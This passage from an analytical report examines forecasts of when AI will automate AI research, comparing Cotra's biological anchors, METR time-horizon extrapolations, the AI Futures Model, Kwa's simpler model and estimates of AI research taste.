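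The size of the requirement is the weakest part of the argument. Evidence since 2020 favours the lower anchors, at least for research done on computers. Most of the Claude models of 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations. If methods have become three to ten times as efficient each year since 2020, a run of 10^26 operations is equivalent to one of between 7 × 10^28 and 10^32 with 2020 methods. The medium-horizon median is 300 times higher than the top of that range. If AI takes over a leading developer's research within the next few years, the short-horizon anchor will probably have been closer.

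Pretraining provides feedback on every token, and Cotra had suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. A model that can work on a task for hours could therefore still have a short effective horizon in training. The length of the tasks that AI can finish can differ a great deal from Cotra's horizons, although Alexander treats it as a test of them.

Treating better methods as a multiplier works well for similar models over short periods, but less well across six years in which the sources of progress changed. This is why the range in 2020 terms covers more than a factor of a thousand. Projections of affordable compute are much more certain, but only until about 2030, when spending and electricity start to limit growth.

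An affordable training run doesn't guarantee that transformative AI will follow soon. Developers also need suitable training tasks, and few exist for research taste. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. She thought it was too pessimistic about later dates because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

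### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that this way of forecasting was mistaken. A brain and a computer program can reach the same result by very different processes, so the amount of computation one uses doesn't constrain the amount the other needs. An engineer in 1900 who knew exactly how much energy an albatross uses would still have had no idea when people would fly, because aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Yudkowsky also expected a change of method too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner.

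One reply is that Cotra's model estimates when brute force would be enough to build transformative AI. Epoch AI describes this date as a soft upper bound on arrival, because a cleverer method would only bring it forward. This answers much of the objection if the model's compute requirement is too high or about right. But the most likely date need not be close to the upper bound, and many readers used 2050 as a central forecast.

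Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and concluded that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted hadn't happened. Scaling laws had mostly held, and he didn't consider reasoning models a large enough change to count. He thought Yudkowsky had still been right to expect AI before 2050, because it could arrive early through either a new method or rapid success with existing ones, and the second seemed to be happening.

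Alexander also defended the anchors, noting that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and that a forecast using only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. He admitted that this might have been luck. The result is weak evidence that brains constrain AI, because with medians spanning thirteen orders of magnitude, almost any plausible requirement would have been close to one of them. Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors therefore still holds, even though the new method he expected has not appeared so far.

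### What the forecasts got wrong

Alexander attributed Cotra's late date mainly to her low estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while later data from Epoch AI suggested 200%, or a tripling each year. Cotra had said that she researched this part of the model least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark.

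The simple calculation from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor shows how much each error mattered.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 29 | 2049 |
| Physical compute corrected to 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 17 | 2037 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected to 3-fold | 5.6-fold | 15 | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |

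Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations, but in this calculation the forecast's slow growth in physical compute contributed almost as much to the error. Alexander credits Cotra with nearly predicting the growth in spending. That is fair for the years before 2025, but she expected a slowdown afterwards that hasn't come. Using Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time unadjusted would have given about 2043, so Cotra's cautious adjustment added about six years.

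Davidson's model made similar mistakes. It originally gave about 2040 for full automation, although Alexander's review puts the date at 2043. In 2025, John Crox, whose work Alexander used for the comparison, reran it with Epoch AI's data and got about 2030. New growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. With Davidson's gap unchanged, this estimate cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Combining the lower requirement with the new growth rates gave late 2028. Updated versions of the model that allow for slower growth in spending and other uncertainties give dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

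Even the updated model may have underestimated how quickly AI would automate research. In Crox's central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Automating 20% would make researchers only 1.25 times as productive, even if those tasks then took no time. Kwa concluded that coding agents had already more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, which by the same calculation would correspond to automating at least 50% of tasks. Cotra's 2026 estimate of a roughly tenfold gain in labour would correspond to about 90%. These estimates are uncertain and measure help with research rather than complete automation of separate tasks, but both are well above the scenario's 20% threshold.

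Cotra's model also gave too narrow a range. According to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out one reason, which was that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices instead of ranges that could change over time. The blogger nostalgebraist had also warned that such an elaborate model could depend on only one or two roughly guessed numbers. He worried mostly about Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing.

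Alexander is somewhat encouraged by how close the model comes once its growth rates are corrected. That comparison leaves all of Cotra's other numbers unchanged, but she might have reconsidered some of them in 2020 if the model had given 2031. She had already raised the lifetime estimate because it implied dates that seemed too early.

Faster growth has made the choice of anchor less important, though it still matters. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Covering that gap would take about 18 years at the growth rate Cotra expected after 2025 and nearly seven years at 10.7-fold a year, which is still far more than the difference between most current forecasts of automated AI research.

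## Thresholds drawn from task length

By late 2025, models were completing software tasks that took skilled people hours, so forecasters could extrapolate from AI's past performance instead of comparing AI with a brain. The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in December 2025, keeps Cotra's idea of a required amount of effective compute but estimates that amount by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Later stages cover research taste and its effects.

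An AI system is an Automated Coder if it could replace all the human coders at a present-day company, using 5% of the company's compute, without making the work slower than it would be with those coders and no AI.

### From a horizon to an amount of compute

METR plots time horizons against release dates. Lifland and his colleagues replace the dates with effective compute, using an estimate of how it would have grown with human researchers alone. They extend the resulting trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, and take the effective compute at that point as the threshold.

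Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then takes 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as much effective compute, and ten doublings take about 2,150 times as much. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, ten doublings would take about 680,000 times as much, so the threshold depends heavily on the doubling time. A wrong estimate of past growth in effective compute matters less for the forecast date. If growth was actually fivefold a year, ten doublings would take only about 214 times as much effective compute, which would still take 40 months to reach if fivefold growth continued.

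Working in compute instead of dates helps when growth changes. If a chip shortage cut annual compute growth from tenfold to fivefold after the forecaster had fitted the trend, the 2,150-fold increase would take almost five years instead of 40 months. A trend fitted to release dates would not account for that delay, or for any speed-up from AI helping with the research.

The model then estimates how much AI helps before it reaches the threshold, using an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve must reach 100% at the threshold and match the developers' estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. A simulation combines this help with projected compute and staff numbers to give a date for reaching the threshold. Up to that point, the model uses the time horizon only to set the threshold, and one of the developers has said that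 biological anchors could set it instead.

### The horizon an Automated Coder would need

The required horizon is a guess, and informed people's guesses vary widely. In the forecasts published with AI 2027, Lifland set it at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half, about 80 times shorter. Lifland's estimate for the AI Futures Model was about 130 years. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed.

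Making the required task length ten times longer adds log2(10), or 3.3, doublings. That delays the Automated Coder by about 13 months if each doubling takes four months and by 23 months if each takes seven, METR's older long-run figure. The latest measurements are closer to the faster rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table starts from a 40-hour week in November 2026 and counts 2,000 working hours to a year.

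| Required horizon | Doublings still needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 10 years | 9.0 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 130 years | 12.7 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |

These dates assume steady exponential growth and no further acceleration from AI. They are also slightly early for the AI Futures Model, which uses the 80% success horizon instead of the longer 50% horizon. The two horizons used to grow at the same rate, but a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that they had begun to diverge. Another reader suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

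The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so this one measurement makes the date as uncertain as a tenfold disagreement over the requirement would. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) had just enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. The November update added much longer tasks, though most of their human times are estimated rather than measured.

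Treating failed human attempts differently matters less. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling. It would be more serious if METR's stronger testers worked on the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than typical testers, making long tasks look shorter than they should, which could distort the doubling time as well as the level of the horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR. Kokotajlo had raised the same concern, and had also noted that the curve fitting can lower a model's horizon when the model gets better at some of the tasks.

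### Test tasks and real work

The 130-year figure makes more sense as a correction for the difference between METR's tasks and paid work than as the length of a real project, since nobody works alone on a piece of software for that long. Paid work seldom has an automatic test of success. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their results fell substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running tests on it.

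Software that passes its tests can still be unacceptable. METR asked software project maintainers to review code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, according to METR's research notes. If that proportion held for tasks of every length, a model would produce acceptable work only a quarter of the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. It would have to pass the tests every time to raise that to half. The comparison is harsh because a human programmer can revise a rejected change, but the agents got no feedback from the maintainers.

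Running a model repeatedly doesn't make it succeed at every task near its time horizon. METR examined the results of an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts could help only with the rest. A developer also can't get a long horizon by adding up short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its long tasks are ones such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

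Workplace results suggest that the correction should be large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index. The investor Ramez Naam compared internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with estimates based on METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam put the 80%-success horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

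A gap of that size equals a little over five doublings, which would take about 20 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. It also makes Lifland's requirement seem less strange. Dividing a 130-year horizon on METR's tasks by 33 or 41 gives three or four years of real work, which is a reasonable requirement for a system that has to replace a whole coding staff. The same division would reduce Jurkovic's month and a half to about a day.

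This conversion assumes the gap is constant. If it grows, ability at real work is improving more slowly than the chart implies, and a one-off correction won't be enough. Naam thinks AI 2027 overstates real-world ability more than a hundredfold and that the discrepancy has roughly tripled since June 2026. His figures come from two companies that do different kinds of work and record it differently, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of how fast it is changing.

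### Whether later doublings come faster

The AI Futures Model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. Call it g, and measure the effort for each doubling in factors of ten of effective compute. If g is 1, every doubling takes the same effort and the horizon grows exponentially. If g is 0.9, each takes 10% less than the last. When effective compute grows at a steady rate, the same pattern applies to time, so n doublings take

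T × (1 − g^n) ÷ (1 − g),

where T is the time the first one takes. With g below 1, the total can never exceed T ÷ (1 − g), however many doublings there are. The horizon then becomes infinite on a definite date.

| g | From one week to 130 years, if T is 4 months | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 | 29 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 51 months | Never |
| 1.1 | 94 months | Never |

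The choice of g also affects how much the required horizon matters. Raising the horizon from ten years to 130 adds 15 months to the forecast if g is 1, but less than two months if g is 0.8.

The effect is even larger in the full model. Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that this parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo kept his other settings and found that a purely exponential trend delayed it from 2029 to 2034. Another user of the published model set g to 1 and got 2042.

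Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer a value below 1 because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. A value below 1 is also intuitive, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from an hour's work to two may require learning to plan.

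The theoretical argument is sound if one accepts its premise, but it doesn't establish when the trend bends. The horizon could double steadily until it reaches 130 years and rise sharply only afterwards, in which case g should be 1 for the whole period that determines the date of the Automated Coder.

In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made a more basic objection to the version of the model behind AI 2027. Infinitely many curves are "superexponential", meaning that they rise faster than an exponential. titotal drew two, each with three fitted parameters, and both matched METR's data closely. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. titotal also criticised the model for starting every simulation from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, as if METR had measured it without error, and for extending the recent doubling time instead of estimating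 the long-run trend.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to make changes. The AI Futures Model treats the early help from AI more carefully and lets users choose an exponential trend. But the objection about the curve's shape still applies, as Kwa's 21-year range shows.

METR's data help only a little with the choice. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Progress then sped up, from a doubling about every seven months to one about every four. That could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, but Kokotajlo leaned against this reading in December 2025 because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and companies had begun greatly scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024. He expected progress to slow again once it took up most of their training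 compute. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no such slowdown yet.

A rough check shows why another year of measurements hasn't settled the matter. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Doubling every four months (g = 1) would bring that to 40 hours after a year, which is the working week METR now reports. If g were 0.9 and the first doubling also took four months, the horizon would have reached 52 hours. METR cannot distinguish 40 hours from 52, because its interval for a single model runs from 5 to 66 hours. Yet the two values of g give dates almost two years apart for a 130-year horizon.

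Fithian found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model improving at a constant rate would pass through that range quickly and appear to accelerate. Outside it, difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, as it would under steady exponential growth. This is mild evidence for a g near 1 in the range METR has tested, but it can't rule out a change at lengths of months or years, for which METR has few tasks or none.

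### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa considers time horizon too poorly defined to fix a parameter with so much influence. He built a model without it, using 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It predicts directly how much of AI research AI can do. The first of its two equations describes the growth of S, the efficiency of the developer's methods:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

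L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The factor 1 ÷ (1 − f) is the gain in labour from automating part of the work, and α and ζ are Cobb-Douglas exponents. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If labour and compute stay fixed, each doubling of S cuts its growth rate by about a fifth when β is 0.3 and by half when β is 1.

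The second equation links effective compute, C × S, to automation:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_half)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how readily gains in ability turn into automation. The automated share follows a logistic curve, which rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching either. Each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) grow by a factor of e, or 2.72. Starting from 50%, successive increases of this size raise the automated share to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. Kwa chose the curve for its simplicity and because he expects that, once AI does most of the research, each further gain in ability will automate a constant fraction of what is left.

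| Parameter | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| α ÷ (α + ζ), labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Growth of C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

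Kwa describes the whole list as "basically educated guesses", taken from other timeline models and from asking around. Compute growth has the most support, since its near-term value agrees with Epoch AI's estimates. He ran the model many times with values drawn at random from the ranges and got a median date of 2032 for 99% automation.

A hand calculation using the midpoints of his ranges gives nearly the same answer. If AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the odds were 0.6. At 99% the odds are 99, which is 165 times as high. With 1/v at 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. If it grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The calculation leaves out the later slowdown in compute growth, the growing difficulty of finding improvements and the help from AI, which evidently nearly cancel out.

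AI's help has a surprisingly small effect because Kwa gives labour a low exponent. At the midpoints, α is about 0.21, compared with the 0.55 that Greenblatt uses. Raising the automated share from 37.5% to 99% multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 62 but research output by only 2.4, the same increase that compute growth alone produces in 16 months.

The slowness of automation, 1/v, matters far more. Changing it from 1.5 to 4.2 in the hand calculation moves the date from early 2029 to 2034. In Kwa's own sensitivity test, 1/v and β also delay the result most. A β of 0.9 gives 2034, and the date reaches 2036 only when both parameters are high. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

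That conclusion is stronger than the model alone can support. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it and says he hasn't thought much about the exact parameter values. He deliberately made some cautious choices, such as ruling out complete automation and faster-than-exponential growth in ability, but he also made a less cautious one by treating labour and compute as easier to substitute for each other than the AI Futures Model does. Kwa takes the similar results as a sign that the larger model's conclusions hold in a simpler model. But he borrowed some of its structure and assumptions, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm those conclusions.

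He also thinks it is probably not feasible to backtest the model by running it on past data and comparing its output with what happened. The main effect in the model is AI automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025, so a model could reproduce the years up to 2024 perfectly even with a badly wrong value of v.

The months since February allow a small test of the model's forecast. At the midpoints of its ranges, the model implies that AI was multiplying research labour about 2.3-fold by November 2026. With f and v at the most favourable end of their ranges, the figure is about fivefold. In July, Kwa argued that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, which is consistent with the lower figure. Cotra's rough estimate of tenfold is well above both.

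METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz considers this unsurprising, but it is harder to reconcile with the model. By Cotra's reasoning, methods could have been improving about 2.5 times as fast. If α is 0.21, automation alone would have to multiply labour 76-fold to produce that speedup. If α is 0.35, the highest value Kwa's ranges allow, the increase would have to be 14-fold, not far above the 12-fold increase that Anthropic's staff report. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or something else, such as extra experiment compute, produced much of the acceleration.

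Kwa suggests estimating f by running randomised trials, analysing transcripts of people working with coding agents, and asking developers' staff. Measuring v requires a series of such studies, or a yearly list of the tasks that developers have handed over to AI. Kokotajlo, too, would rather extrapolate from coding speed-ups than from time horizons, if someone had been reliably studying those speed-ups every six months for the past few years.

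## Matching the top human researchers

An AI that replaced a developer's whole coding staff would still need people to choose the experiments and work out what the results meant. The AI Futures Model has a later milestone for automating this work too, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research and matches the top human researcher's research taste. Forecasters can at least extend a measured trend for coding, but they have no such trend for research taste. They also don't all mean the same thing by "matching".

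### What matching could mean

The easiest version of this milestone to test is an AI scoring as well as top researchers on set tasks. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, asked forecasters what would follow if an AI scored 1.4 on RE-Bench, a set of day-long problems in AI research engineering. One participant described that score as roughly the average of the best human scores. But set tasks don't test the ability to choose a problem or decide what counts as success, which is largely what companies pay their top researchers to do.

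Equal value per experiment is a stricter standard. Given the same chips, the experiments the AI chooses must improve the developer's methods as much as those a top researcher would choose. This is close to "research taste" in the AI Futures Model.

Comparing output at equal cost also means counting wages. Suppose a top researcher costs $5 million a year and directs $50 million of experiments. An AI whose labour was free could spend all $55 million on experiments, so it would match the researcher even if each experiment were worth only 91% as much. If the researcher directed $5 million of experiments, 50% would be enough. Cheap labour therefore makes up for poor research taste only when spending on experiments is low relative to wages.

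In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues place the Superhuman AI Researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The model's 2025 definition considered only research taste. It required an AI that would give a present-day company the taste it would have if every researcher were as skilled as the top one.

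An AI workforce that writes and runs experiments extremely quickly could meet the newer definition even if it chose somewhat worse experiments than the best people would. People could also still be useful at that point, because the definition compares AI with a human team that has no AI, and a company might do better with both.

### Research taste as a number

The AI Futures Model gives each researcher a position on the human distribution of skill and converts it into the value of the experiments that the researcher chooses:

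value per experiment = 3.7^(z ÷ 3.1).

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the median. A median researcher has a z of 0 and a value of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, has a z of 3.1 and a value of 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.5.

For an AI, z rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

z = z₀ + k × log10(E ÷ E₀).

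E₀ is the effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder, z₀ is its taste at that point, and k is the number of standard deviations its taste gains with each tenfold rise in effective compute. As the AI improves, it takes over from every researcher it surpasses, and the model averages taste across the company. The table shows the results if taste among the company's staff follows the human distribution and everyone with worse taste than the AI adopts its choices.

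| AI's position | Value of the AI's own experiments | Company average | Gain over having no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below the median | 0.66 | 1.11 | 2% |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 1 SD above | 1.53 | 1.59 | 46% |
| 2 SD above | 2.33 | 2.34 | 114% |
| 3.1 SD above | 3.70 | 3.70 | 239% |

Most of the benefit comes after an AI's research taste surpasses the median researcher's. An AI that only matches the median makes the average experiment 12% more valuable, whereas one that matches the best researcher in a thousand makes it 3.4 times as valuable. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments a company can run, so the effect is the same as running 3.4 times as many.

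Kwa, who studied the model before building his simpler one, doubted that it should average across researchers. Under that method, the best researcher in a company of a thousand contributes about a third of 1% of the total, but that person may set the direction for hundreds of others. One of the developers replied that they had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time. If a few people determine most of a company's direction, an AI with median taste is worth even less than the table suggests, and one with top-level taste could be worth more.

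The scale has the same weakness as the ECI (see *General capability*), because the model assumes that an AI needs the same increase in effective compute to go from the median to one standard deviation above it as to go from two to three. The problem gets worse beyond the human range. Nine standard deviations above the median would mean experiments worth about 50 times a median researcher's, and Kwa had no idea whether anyone that skilled could find ideas that good. The developers cap taste, but they have no researchers at that level to estimate the cap from.

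### Where the parameters come from

The model's developers say that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". The taste parameters include both kinds.

A survey with 12 responses gives the shape of the conversion formula a little support. If every standard deviation multiplies value by the same factor, as the formula assumes, the gain per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The median ratio of these two gains was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. Both fit the formula, but the developer who reported the result advised treating it with great caution. The respondents were also giving opinions about their colleagues' skill, which nobody had measured.

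The developers based the rate of improvement, k, on how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other skills. This is a reasonable starting point when a skill has no record of its own. However, such trends are available only for skills that people have managed to score, which are also the skills that reinforcement learning improves most easily. This estimate of k is therefore probably too high for the parts of research that are hard to score.

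Another parameter is the taste an AI will have when it can do all the coding. Two of the forecasters behind AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* expected the first superhuman coder to have at least median taste, although their definition didn't require it. Kokotajlo described the current method as picking a time horizon and guessing how good an AI with that horizon would be at selecting experiments. He would be somewhat more comfortable guessing that taste starts to improve significantly once AI makes coding ten or a hundred times as fast. With his December 2025 settings, AI reached a median researcher's taste in May 2030, when coding was about ten times as fast, and he thought that sounded about right.

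The formula also makes taste depend only on effective compute. One reader objected that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that taste loses value as the field moves on to problems where old intuitions don't apply. If so, an AI's taste improves at a rate that depends partly on how many experiments it can learn from, and a chip shortage would slow that improvement as well as the experiments.

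### How long the gap takes to close

If an AI's taste is a known distance below the top researcher's, then

years to wait = gap ÷ (k × tenfold rises in effective compute per year).

Suppose the gap is two standard deviations and effective compute rises tenfold a year. The gap closes in four years if each tenfold rise adds half a standard deviation, and in two years if it adds a full standard deviation. Starting one standard deviation lower would add two years in the slow case and one in the fast case.

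Lifland and colleagues use a much faster rate, which *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports as three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An AI at the human median would then need just over a year to match the best in a thousand, or about seven months if progress were 1.7 times as fast. At half a standard deviation a year, the same improvement would take more than six years at the 2025 pace. The choice of rate can therefore move the date by more than five years.

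Using a simple extrapolation of taste, Lifland and colleagues estimate that the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters. They also ran the full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the figure they had inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The median date in those runs was February 2027, which is earlier partly because AI in the median run already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

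That is almost four years earlier than under Kokotajlo's settings, yet nobody had measured a jump in research taste in the meantime. The new figure is the level of taste at which the model reproduces the observed speed-up. By the model's own logic, this is a weak way to estimate taste. Going from one standard deviation below the median to the median raises the average value of experiments by only about 10%, so AIs at either level would produce nearly the same speed-up. AIs would take about four months to get from the lower level to the higher one if their taste improved by three standard deviations a year, and two years if it improved by half a standard deviation a year.

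Other extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues don't need a figure for taste. One extends the labour gains that staff have reported and gives mid-2028. Another extends Anthropic's graph of how many research tasks the company has automated, and how fully, and gives late 2027. The agreement is some reassurance about the general timing, but all of these methods extend trends from a period when people still chose the research directions, so the same obstacle could make them all wrong.

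The value of k also affects what happens after the milestone. Imagine that AI does all the research and that only its taste improves, with no more chips or faster coding. Better taste leads to better methods, which raise effective compute and improve taste again. In the model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes

2^(β ÷ m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Here m is the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress speeds up if m is larger than β. With the developers' median settings from December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so progress from taste alone gradually slowed. Raising m by about a quarter would have been enough to tip it into acceleration, as happened in 38% of their simulations. Nobody can estimate m to within a quarter from present evidence.

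### Tests of research judgement

In its June 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but had too few hard tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities.

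When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September, it added a test of open-ended research with a written report, a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and a test of conceptual argument. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had access to the model for ten working days, which is long enough to see how a model plans a project but too short to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

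The November tests by Kinniment and colleagues covered public models, and METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation designs of newer models, including Opus 5.5, had become borderline, and a model that close to passing can be judged useless in one round of tests and useful in the next. Still, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

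These results fit poorly with the inference that AI had a median researcher's taste by September 2026, since a median researcher at a leading developer would presumably design a useful evaluation some of the time. But designing evaluations is a different skill from choosing training experiments, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at both. The direct tests are better evidence of whether AI has good judgement today, because the inference depends on the rest of the model being right.

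In April 2026, METR classified the human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun. Such a classification can separate having an idea from writing the code for it, which benchmark scores usually mix together. But the list of records leaves out failed attempts. A researcher who breaks the record with one idea in ten and an agent that needs a thousand attempts each get one entry, although the researcher's ideas succeed a hundred times as often. Entrants can also test an idea in minutes on eight chips, so many attempts can make up for poor judgment about which ideas to try, to a degree that would be impossible in a large training run.

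Results from ordinary work also suggest some caution about the other benchmarks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than extending METR's chart would predict. This is evidence about task length rather than taste, but a developer can't hand over a research programme to an AI that often fails at the tasks within it.

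One could measure taste directly by giving AI and human researchers the same budget of chips, letting each choose experiments, and comparing the improvements. Kwa thinks such studies are already possible. They would be expensive because they require many experiments. Suppose a tenth of a median researcher's experiments succeed and value depends only on the success rate. A researcher one standard deviation better would succeed about 15% of the time, and telling the two apart reliably would take roughly 600 experiments from each. If the better researcher were two standard deviations above the median, it would take about 120 each. A developer could easily afford this with small models, but the result would show taste in small experiments only.

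### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematics is the field hardest to reconcile with the view that AI will be slow to acquire judgement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

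A checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it will help complete the proof. Finding a long proof requires many choices about what to try and what to abandon, and generations of the best mathematicians had failed to find one for this problem. By Alpöge's account, Claude was well ahead by the end of that search, so it must have some of the judgement people call taste. The case is weaker evidence that AI could make the best staff unnecessary, since Alpöge guided the approach and mathematicians had long agreed that the problem was important.

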